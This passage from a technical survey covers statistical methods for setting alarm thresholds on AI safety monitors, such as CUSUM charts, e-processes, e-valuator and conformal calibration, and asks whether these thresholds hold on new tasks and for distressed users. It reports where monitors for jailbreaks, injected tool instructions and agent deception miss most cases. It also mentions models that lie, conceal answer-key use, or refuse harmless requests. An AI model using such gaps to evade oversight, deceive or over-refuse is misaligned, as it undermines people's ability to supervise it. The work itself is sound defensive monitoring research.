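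The 15-turn conversation above could equally be a bereaved person talking about a parent. If grief raises every score by one standard deviation, a three-sigma limit triggers in about 29% of 15-turn conversations, assuming independent turns. The CUSUM triggers in well over half of them, because it is tuned to detect a lasting one-sigma rise. Accumulating evidence therefore harms people whose distress lasts, although it helps those whose distress is brief. Comparing each user's scores with those from their own first few turns would help if the scores were high from the start, but not if they climbed during the conversation.

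### Charts on activations

Yan and colleagues built SafeDream, the most complete example of a CUSUM on activations. At each turn of a conversation, SafeDream reads one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the activations, converts the score to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of benign conversations. It adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero.

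When the sum is high but still below the limit, a small model simulates eight possible attack continuations and eight benign ones, each three turns long. If the attack continuations push the sum far above the benign ones, the system raises the alarm early. Removing this step reduced the average warning before the model's first harmful reply from 1.11 turns to 0.53.

Removing the CUSUM had these effects on the study's main benchmark:

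| | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Warning before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CUSUM | 7.9% | 88.7% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 13.8% | 93.8% | 1.49 turns |

The monitor without a CUSUM caught more attacks and caught them sooner, but it also raised more false alarms, as lowering a threshold would. The comparison doesn't match the false alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether accumulation is better than raising the threshold. The conversations average about five turns, which leaves few turns over which to accumulate evidence. The benign conversations are synthetic and share their topics with the attacks, so they are a fair test for misuse but provide little evidence about distress.

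EWMAs are more common and are usually taken over tokens, as in Cunningham and colleagues' deployed probes. *AERIC* (2026) smooths a hidden-state score with λ = 0.3 and compares the result with a fixed threshold.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared detectors at a matched false alarm rate. The detectors used text statistics and token probabilities, not activations, to notice when a model starts making things up. A linear score on single tokens took 31 tokens to react, a nonlinear one took 18, and a recurrent network that accumulates evidence took 11–13. Most of the gain came from a better score, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. Each detector caught under a third of the cases, and the delays count only the cases it caught.

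A run length can also mislead. Itkin's setting allows one false alarm per 100 tokens on average, but a typical text has about 120 tokens, so a clean text would raise roughly one false alarm. Itkin calculates that keeping false alarms to 1% of clean texts would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 tokens.

A CUSUM can also stay high for too long. In *CUSP* (2026), a study of off-road robots, a CUSUM detected more hazards than an EWMA or a limit on single readings at the same overall false alarm budget. But an underlying score trained on a different label sometimes produced very large false values, and each one held the sum above the limit for many frames. The conversation in the table has the same problem on a smaller scale. The sum is 6.0 after turn 15, and ordinary turns reduce it by an average of 0.5 each, so it would take about 12 of them to return to zero. An operator can reset the sum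 after a human review, or limit how much any one turn can add.

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) describes an extreme case. A rule-based engine read the text of a coding agent's actions and estimated how frustrated a person would be in the agent's place. In all five runs, the estimate passed its threshold within 12 to 21 actions and stayed above it until the end. Triggers based on the engine's state fired on 39–83% of actions.

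The first version of the paper attributed this to agents that never recover. A later erratum attributes it instead to the engine, whose decay never ran and whose eight rules could not lower the estimate. The reported firing rates are still correct, but they result from an estimate that could not fall rather than from the agents' behavior. A CUSUM avoids this problem by subtracting an allowance k from each score, provided that benign scores average less than k.

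Modgil also asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted one 56-action run. They agreed barely more than they would have by chance, and no action was marked by all three. Any measure of how early a monitor reacts depends on labels like these.

### Charts without a bell curve

An operator can avoid assuming that scores are normally distributed by replacing each score with its rank among benign calibration turns. Ranks have a known distribution whatever the distribution of the scores. But ranking doesn't remove the correlation between turns, so a CUSUM of ranks can still trigger too often.

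A more complete solution treats each conversation as one example. The operator runs the chart on every benign calibration conversation, records the highest value it reaches in each, and applies the order-statistic rule of the third view to those maxima. With 999 conversations, a 1% target and 95% confidence, the threshold h is the fifth-highest maximum. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proves this guarantee for any score computed step by step, including a CUSUM or an EWMA. Only the conversations have to be independent, so turns within a conversation may be correlated in any way. The guarantee bounds the share of benign conversations that ever trigger the chart, which is easier to interpret than a run length. That share is still an average over all users, so a chart certified this way may trigger mostly on conversations about grief.

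### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

A monitor that runs an ordinary test with a 1% false alarm rate after each of 15 independent turns has a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The test is valid only if the number of checks is fixed in advance, and nobody knows how long a conversation will last.

An e-process avoids this problem. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, turn by turn, that the conversation is dangerous. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the conversation is benign, so that the expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops. Ville's inequality then says that

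P(wealth ever reaches 1/α | benign) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 100. If that happened in more than 1% of benign conversations, the expected wealth at stopping would exceed 1, which the rules forbid. A monitor that triggers at 100 therefore raises a false alarm in at most 1% of benign conversations, however long they are. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) builds such a process by multiplying the results of successive bets.

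For example, suppose 10% of benign turns and 50% of dangerous turns score above some level. A high turn multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other turn multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The bet is fair in a benign conversation because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1. If the first five turns are high, high, low, high and high, the wealth goes from 1 to 5, 25, 14, 69 and 347, and the monitor triggers at the fifth turn.

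The CUSUM is closely related because, for bell curves one standard deviation apart, the logarithm of each bet's multiplier is z − 0.5, the same amount the CUSUM adds with k = 0.5. In the 15-turn conversation, the wealth would reach 27 at turn 11, above the 20 needed for an alarm at α = 5%, and 90 at turn 15, just short of the 100 needed for 1%.

Unlike a CUSUM, an e-process has no floor at zero. Because of the floor, a CUSUM will eventually trigger in any conversation that goes on long enough, while the e-process's bound on the false-alarm probability holds at any length. But without a floor, the e-process reacts slowly to a late change. If 3 of the first 29 turns are high, as expected in a benign conversation, the wealth falls to about 0.00003. If the conversation then became dangerous, the wealth would take about 30 more turns on average to reach 100.

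*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors whether a model's stated probabilities stay accurate. It handles late changes by dividing the initial stake among gamblers who start at different times. The bound still holds for their combined wealth, but each gambler starts with only a fraction of the stake and so has to win more.

Ville's inequality doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, but it does require each bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far in a benign conversation. Suppose that after one high turn, a benign user has a 40% chance of another because the subject is still painful. The next bet then multiplies the wealth by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 2.3 on average, so the guarantee no longer holds.

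### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues developed e-valuator to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. A separate verifier scores each step, and the ideal wealth after t steps is a ratio of two probabilities for the whole sequence of scores so far:

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failure) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | success)

This e-process accounts for correlation because it uses the whole sequence. It also has the fastest expected growth on a log scale of all e-processes when the run is going to fail.

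Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. The method then divides the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds of failure. If 90% of runs succeed and the classifier now gives this run a 20% chance of success, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.1) = 36.

An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so an alarm at 1/α is not guaranteed to keep the false-alarm rate below α. The main version of e-valuator therefore takes the highest M from each successful calibration run and sets its threshold from those values with the order-statistic rule. This applies the third view's certificate to a score that depends on the whole run so far.

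In tests on six datasets with three agents, it kept false alarms under the limit. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a limit of 40%, the results were:

| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Certified threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator clearly did better than the certified threshold on the raw score, but that threshold produced less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Tied scores may partly explain this, since for two of the three agents the verifier was a language model that stated its probability as text. A 40% limit is far looser than a conversation monitor could accept. With the method's usual settings, a 1% limit would need at least 765 successful calibration runs.

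### A single threshold against e-valuator

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested whether these methods are worth using by comparing two versions of e-valuator with a monitor that triggers the first time any step's score crosses a fixed threshold. One version of e-valuator triggers at 1/α, and the other uses the calibrated threshold. They set the simpler monitor's fixed threshold in two ways, by conformal risk control and by an upper confidence bound.

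None of the signals came from activation probes. The datasets and signals were:

| Dataset | What the monitor should catch | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | Wrong solutions | A 7-billion-parameter model that scores each reasoning step |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, multi-turn conversations | Successful attacks | Llama Guard, a safety classifier, run on the conversation so far |
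| FineHarm, single exchanges | Harmful replies | A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to detect harm token by token |

The false alarm rate stayed within the limit except on Mistral's solutions, where the version of e-valuator that triggers at 1/α exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits. This can happen when the bets are based on estimated probabilities.

Neither approach consistently detected more. On mathematics, the version of e-valuator that exceeded its limit detected the most at strict settings, while the calibrated version and the confidence-bound threshold detected about the same amount. Calibrated e-valuator did best on the red-teaming conversations, and the single threshold did best on FineHarm. The signal made a bigger difference than the rule. Detection came close to 100% on FineHarm, which resembled the detector's training data, but stayed below 80% on red teaming.

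The single threshold was faster. On mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while e-valuator flagged them much later. This conflicts with Sadhuka and colleagues, who found e-valuator faster than a certified threshold on the raw score. The two studies used different verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only on the failures each monitor caught, which can make a monitor look slower if it also catches slow, difficult cases. In the red-teaming result, which is the most relevant to conversations, the sequential test caught more but took longer.

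Schirmer and colleagues also set a fixed threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms. This worked on mathematics, although a strict limit on misses led to many false alarms.

The last experiment replaced the step-scoring model with a signal that takes almost no extra compute, the probability that Mistral itself gave to the least likely token in each step. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%, and all four monitors became much worse at detection. An activation probe takes nearly as little compute as token probabilities, but like the step-scoring model, it learns from labelled examples, so its results could fall anywhere between the two.

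## Whether certified thresholds hold: what counts as one alarm, and tests on new tasks

A monitor with a certified false alarm rate of 5% might interrupt 5% of harmless turns, 5% of harmless conversations or 5% of benign users in a month. These rates are very different, and researchers disagree about which unit to count. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests whether probes can detect deception by AI agents, counts false alarms per turn. Schirmer and colleagues count at most one false alarm per output, however many of its steps cross the threshold. Gao argues that even a whole output can be too small a unit, because an agent may attempt the same task several times and the reviewers' workload depends on the whole task.

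### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless task gives the monitor n chances to trigger, each with probability p. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them triggers is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this grows quickly:

| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

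Without independence, the rate per task can be anywhere between p and min(1, np). It is at least p because the first chance alone triggers that often, and at most np because adding up the n probabilities counts every task with an alarm at least once. The rate equals p if all the chances in a task trigger together, and np if no task ever has two alarms. With ten chances per task, a 5% rate per chance could mean false alarms on anywhere from 5% to 50% of tasks. The rate per task can't be calculated from the rate per chance alone, so it has to be measured directly.

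*AgentDecept* shows why it matters whether false alarms are counted per turn or per run. Its probe for falsification catches 56.8% of deceptive runs, with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At that rate, 33% of harmless 20-turn runs would have at least one false alarm if turns were independent. If they weren't, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

The effect is even larger for tokens. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a monitor flagging tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000 if it were to raise a false alarm on just 5% of normal responses.

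### Calibrating on the highest score

An operator can avoid these conversions by setting the threshold from the highest score in each benign calibration conversation, as in the certified control charts described earlier. This works because a conversation triggers the monitor at least once if and only if its highest score is above the threshold.

De Negri and colleagues set thresholds for probes that warn when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They chose each threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation responses raised any alarm. On new prompts from the same sources, between 4.5% and 5.6% of normal responses did, depending on the probe, even though a response could run to 4,096 tokens. The method assumes that future responses have similar lengths, since longer ones give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. All the probes also flagged a larger share of tokens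 late in long normal responses.

False alarms can also be counted per user per month. If each benign user has 30 conversations in a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, then 26% of these users get at least one false alarm when the conversations are independent. At the other extreme, the same number of false alarms could all fall on 1% of users, who would get one in each of their 30 conversations.

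To limit false alarms to 1% of users, the operator takes each benign user's highest score over a month as one calibration example. A 95% certificate then needs at least 299 users observed for a month. The threshold also has to rise, because with 30 independent conversations per user, the false-alarm rate per conversation must fall from 1% to about 0.034%. In the earlier bell-curve example, this reduces detection from 37% to 8% of adversarial conversations. An adversary who made 30 independent attempts would still trigger the monitor at least once 92% of the time, but one who needed only a single conversation would usually get through.

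The right unit depends on what the alarm does. A limit per user makes sense if an alarm suspends an account, but a limit per conversation makes more sense if the alarm only changes a reply.

### Gao's audit of four settings

In October 2026, Gao tested whether thresholds with a 95% certificate work on data that played no part in setting them. The audit covers four settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit |
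|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message describes a high-stakes situation | Message |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow instructions hidden in a tool's output | Case, with ten attempts |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Task template |

Each setting has separate data for fitting the monitors, setting the thresholds and testing. In AgentDojo, the split was 345, 119 and 119 cases, with no user task in more than one part. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. For each case in the threshold-setting data, Gao took the highest score among the safe attempts. Gao then applied the order-statistic rule to these scores to set thresholds for 5% and 10% false alarms, and fixed the thresholds before running the test once. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counts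 towards both the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the published training data. Results on the other 762 were similar.

For each setting, the audit compares a monitor that reads only text, one that reads activations and one that combines them. The text monitor is a fairly strong competitor, since in every setting except Models Under Pressure it includes forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. These are the test results, with all rates in percent:

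| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models Under Pressure** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Activations | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| Combined | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| **LASR** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
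| Activations | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
| Combined | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | | |
| Text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| Combined, last token | 0.799 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| Activations, mean | 0.922* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| **ST-WebAgentBench** | | | | | |
| Activations, last token | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

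\* Computed on single attempts; the other AgentDojo values compare whole cases.

Activations help in the first two settings. In Models Under Pressure, adding them to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points, with a 95% range of 15 to 43. At the 10% limit, the estimated gain was 8 points, but the true gain could be zero. In AgentDojo, adding activations did not improve detection. No monitor met the audit's requirement of 80% detection at both limits, though some operators would accept a lower rate.

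The audit didn't measure what reviews or blocked actions cost, so it can't show whether any of these monitors would be worth running. The settings also differ too much to give an average success rate for activation monitors, but they do show that a threshold can fail for different reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

### Too little calibration data

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless task templates for calibration, too few for a 95% certificate at either limit, so the locked monitor never triggers.

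The solution is to use more independent templates. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored browser actions, but the certificate applies to templates, so recording more actions from the same templates doesn't help. A better probe doesn't help either, because the number of templates required is the same however accurate the probe's scores are.

Models Under Pressure has a milder version of the problem. Its calibration set had 69 harmless messages, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score among them. With that threshold, the combined monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless test messages, well below the limit. The threshold for the 10% limit produced 2.3% false alarms and caught 74% of high-stakes messages. With a larger calibration set, the monitor would probably have caught at least that many under the 5% limit.

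### Poor separation among the highest scores

LASR had 372 calibration requests, and more would have made little difference. Even with no safety margin, the activation monitor would have caught 74.7% of refusals at the 5% limit, compared with 71.9% under the certificate. Most of the refusals it missed scored below requests that the model went on to answer, and calibration can't change the order of the scores.

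The most striking result is on AgentDojo, where the monitor that averages activations over the whole request has an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% limit, caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. With only 38 cases, a true detection rate of up to about 9% could also produce no detections, but even that rate is far worse than the AUROC suggests. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, and labels the test as having insufficient support.

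When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case instead of ten, the text monitor's detection at the 5% limit rose from 5.3% to 35.7%. That figure comes from 14 unsafe cases. Detection at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. These results are too unstable to predict how the monitor would perform on an agent that tries each task once.

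Other recent tests also show large gaps between AUROC and detection at low false alarm rates. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions for harmful intent in 12 small models, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for each. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) combined scores from every layer in each of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table also includes ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier that Llorente-Saguer tested on the same prompts, and the falsification probe from *AgentDecept*.

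| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, direction fitted to rank prompts | 0.982 | 1% | 79.7% |
| Harmful intent, difference of averages | 0.975 | 1% | 70.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 1% | 30.4% |
| Unsafe prompts, scores from all layers | 0.955 | 3% | 64.3% |
| Unsafe prompts, scores from all layers | 0.955 | 5% | 75.0% |
| Falsification by agents | 0.979 | 1% of turns | 18.9% |
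| Falsification by agents | 0.979 | 2% of turns | 56.8% |

The first two directions differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in detection. The detection figures are fairly generous, because Llorente-Saguer used the test results themselves to find the threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. The test also had only 750 benign prompts, so seven or eight of them determine that threshold.

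Only a better score can fix poor separation, and training for a higher AUROC may not produce one. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where false alarm rates were below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Similar training for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The test results were already known when this work began, so even the improvement at the 10% limit needs to be repeated on fresh data.

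Adding examples of the attacks that a monitor misses can help it detect them, but sometimes makes it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues took 200 of the malicious prompts that their layer-by-layer detector uses for comparison, replaced them with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks, and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

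### Thresholds that don't carry over

AgentDojo had enough calibration cases to set a threshold. With the false alarm limit set at 10%, the activation monitor's rate was certified to be below 8.9%. On the test, it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each raised them on 15 (20.0%). If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur about 0.17% of the time. This calculation assumes that cases are independent, but they come from only four groups of tasks, so the true probability may be higher. Even so, chance seems an unlikely explanation.

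To solve this, the operator needs benign examples from the new tasks, because more calibration cases from the old tasks would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* illustrates how much examples from the new tasks help.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested probes that had been moved from one model to another, using 250 safe prompts, many of which superficially resemble harmful requests. When half of these prompts were used to set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, the rate on the other half was about 5.0% for every scoring method. Setting the threshold on benign prompts from a different collection gave a higher rate. Even with the threshold set on prompts from the same collection, the detection rate ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%, depending on the scoring method.

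Tehabsim and colleagues set alarm thresholds on 200 curated instructions. With these thresholds, linear probes had false alarm rates between 12.4% and 25.6% on two collections of real users' prompts, against a target of 5%. The researchers ruled out sample size as the main reason the thresholds failed, because their layer-by-layer detector had fewer false alarms when they set its thresholds on equally small samples of real prompts.

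Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false alarm rates close to the target but reduced detection. The probe's average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the original detection had come from thresholds that were too low, which had hidden how poorly the probe separated attacks from other prompts.

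Resetting the threshold can therefore also show which problem a monitor has. *The Entanglement Wall* reset the thresholds of the probes that had blocked most of its harmless prompts when each prompt was closely matched to a harmful one. Even with thresholds set on other matched pairs, cross-validated error was between 22.9% and 32.9%, so the old threshold was only part of the problem.

A similar ambiguity affects *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports false alarm rates of 77–94% when a fixed threshold meant to catch 95% of violations is moved between domains, and recommends resetting the threshold for each domain. But its direction for detecting rule violations had an average AUROC of only 0.728 on kinds of data left out of the fitting. If the scores for violations and non-violations formed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would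 mean a false alarm rate of 78% at 95% detection even with a perfectly placed threshold, so poor separation may explain much of the result.

A new version of the model can make the score itself less accurate. When Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted to the new version. Detection at a 1% false alarm rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%. The threshold for that 1% rate already came from the new version's scores, so resetting it could not have recovered the lost detection, but refitting the direction did. In the other three model families, transferring the direction reduced AUROC only slightly.

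New tasks can reduce detection just as sharply. Sim and Park trained their probes on six collections of prompts and tested them on a seventh. On the three hardest collections, the full probe caught 29.1% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false alarm rate. A simpler version, which used only distances to the average safe and unsafe activations, caught 37.5%. The simpler version had the lower AUROC on familiar data, 0.883 compared with 0.955, so an operator who chose by that measure would have picked the probe that did worse on the three hardest collections.

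Some thresholds carry over to new tasks. *Telling FIBS* (2026) set thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores on 2,500 honest examples, then tested the probes on a different kind of lie, in which models concealed that they had used an answer key. On the larger models, one probe caught 53–97% of the lies with false alarm rates between 0% and 7%. On two small models, that probe and another had false alarm rates between 20% and 97%, so a threshold procedure that works on one model may not work on another.

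False alarms can also fall well below the certified limit on new tasks. When De Negri and colleagues moved their probes to programming-contest and medical questions, the false alarm rate fell below 1%, against a limit of 5%. The probes for Llama and Mistral that read the models' unmodified activations still caught almost every repetition loop, but usually too late to prevent it. The share of first alarms that came before the loop began fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. A lower threshold might have recovered some of these early warnings, but the certificate gave no information about whether the threshold could be lowered.

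## Whether an average guarantee protects distressed users

A threshold can keep its certified false alarm rate and still interrupt one group of people far more often than everyone else. Suppose that 5% of benign conversations involve someone in distress, and that a monitor triggers on 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is

0.05 × 10.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1%

An operator who promised an overall false-alarm rate of at most 1% has kept that promise, but the monitor interrupts distressed users 21 times as often as other people, and they receive more than half of its false alarms. The overall rate also depends on the share of users who are distressed. If that share rises to 15%, the overall rate becomes 2%, even though the threshold and each group's rate stay the same.

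### How much an overall limit allows

If a group makes up a share p of benign conversations and the overall false alarm rate is at most α, the group's rate can be as high as α/p. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves that no tighter bound is possible, because all the errors may fall on one group. For a group with a 5% share, a 1% overall limit allows a rate as high as 20%. To guarantee that group a rate of at most 1% through the overall rate alone, the operator would have to keep the overall rate at or below 0.05%.

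Rahman and colleagues studied AI agents that make tool calls, and their limits apply to missed attacks instead of false alarms. A tool call has several fields, and an attacker gains most by changing the ones that decide where an action goes, such as the account that receives a payment. These target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit allows attackers to corrupt about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall rate was only 2.9%, but the monitor let through every attacked target field.

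Medical software has the same problem. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system that silences unnecessary alarms in intensive care, with a 5% limit on unsafe decisions. The rate of unsafe decisions was 2.9% for complete recordings and 7.5% for the few that lacked a usable pulse signal. The second figure comes from only 16 errors, some of which may be repeat counts of the same event. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that an average guarantee failed the patients at highest risk, partly because they were rare and partly because extreme values were more common among them. Distressed users may also be rare and have extreme scores more often.

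### What raises the score in an emotional conversation

The 21-fold difference above is invented. The best evidence for a real difference comes from Lu and colleagues, who measured where conversations in four domains end up on the Assistant Axis: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each and had a language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They used three different models for this role, and people read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural.

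In coding and writing conversations, the average projection drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it ended much lower, which means a higher suspicion score. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. These averages show who is likely to get more false alarms, but not how many, because a false alarm rate depends on how widely individual conversations spread around the average. Real people in distress may also write differently from a model that plays them.

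Lu and colleagues then tested how well a user's message predicts the projection of the model's reply. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and fitted a regression. The messages explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The score therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written. Requests for checklists and practical instructions kept the model near its Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures, such as a user's description of how their hands shook at a pottery class, moved it away. A bereaved person's score would probably fall when they asked how to arrange a funeral and rise when they wrote about the person who died.

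Lu and colleagues also tested how well the projection predicts harmful answers. They used 2,750 openings, each of which assigned Qwen 3 32B a character and asked an unrelated question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. The suspicion score after the opening correlated with that rate at r = 0.39–0.52, so it accounted for 15–27% of the variation. It would predict any single answer less well, because averaging over 440 questions removes much of the noise. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

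A low projection therefore partly reflects the topic and partly reflects risk. A high projection is good evidence of safety, because models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. A low projection is weaker evidence of harm, because many conversations with one are harmless.

Some alarms on distressed users would still be correct if the alarm concerns the model rather than the user. In the two case studies with isolated users, one uncapped model promised to be with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide, and the other endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The projection had fallen in both. An alarm would have correctly flagged a problem in either conversation, although it would have been wrong to treat the users as adversaries.

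### Alarming words in harmless text

Probes trained to detect harmful requests often react to wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

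The form of a sentence also affects whether a probe flags it. Wang and colleagues had a language model make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When the researchers reworded these so that they no longer resembled the original requests, the probes flagged 0–17%. These figures are for the probes' default thresholds, and a higher threshold would reduce them.

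People in distress write about death, pills and violence without asking for anything dangerous, so probes like these would probably flag many of their messages. Removing obvious cues from the training data doesn't prevent all such errors. McKenzie and colleagues had filtered out training examples that a word-counting classifier could easily label, and their probe still gave a false alarm on the food delivery and its emergency exit. In a comparison by He and colleagues, most of the probes mistook talk about game strategy for harmful intent.

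A monitor can also copy a mistake the model makes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for synonyms that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but a monitor that read the end of the request flagged it. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the monitor flagged it only when reading the tokens between the request and the reply, where the activations already reflected the refusal.

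Calibrating on alarming but benign prompts doesn't necessarily solve this, because a threshold that suits one group of harmless prompts may be wrong for another. When the same study set a probe's threshold using only alarming but benign prompts, the probe began to flag other harmless requests. One was a question about Stephen Hawking's scientific work inside a fictitious system-upgrade message. The probe had not flagged this request when its threshold was set on a mixed sample.

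### A separate threshold for each group

The most direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which is called Mondrian calibration. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) applies this to the conformal rule from the third view, using only the group's own benign conversations and its own limit. If all the conversations are exchangeable, those within each group are too, so the earlier argument applies to each group separately. If every group's rate is at most 1%, the rate for any mixture of the groups is also at most 1%, so the limit still holds when the distressed share rises from 5% to 15%.

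The next table uses the invented bell curves from earlier, with ordinary, distressed and adversarial scores centred on 0, 1 and 2.

| Thresholds | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, distressed | Adversaries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for everyone | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 3.33 for everyone | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |
| 2.33 ordinary, 3.33 distressed | 1% | 1% | 37%, or 9% of those who pass as distressed |

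Protecting distressed users with a single threshold reduces detection by three quarters. Using two thresholds avoids most of that loss, but only if the system can distinguish distressed users from others.

### How many distressed conversations this takes

Guaranteeing a limit for each group requires as large a sample from each group as an average guarantee requires from the whole population. At a 1% limit, the conformal rule requires at least 99 benign distressed conversations, and a 95% certificate requires at least 299. If distressed conversations are 5% of benign traffic, an operator who samples at random has to collect and label about 6,000 conversations to find 299 distressed ones. If they are 1%, the operator has to label about 30,000. An operator who wants 95% confidence that five groups all stay within their limits can allow each group a 1% chance of failure, which raises the minimum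 to 459 conversations per group.

Aldirawi and Guo show that no rule for setting a group's threshold can avoid the minimum of 99 calibration conversations. Suppose a rule sets the threshold below the maximum possible score when all 50 of a group's calibration conversations have the lowest possible score. Now imagine 51 conversations in random order, 50 with the lowest score and one with a score above that threshold. The high-scoring one comes last with probability 1/51, or about 2%. When it does, the rule sets the threshold from the 50 low scores and raises a false alarm on the last conversation, so its false alarm rate is above 1%. An operator with fewer than 99 conversations from a group needs data from other groups or an assumption about the scores.

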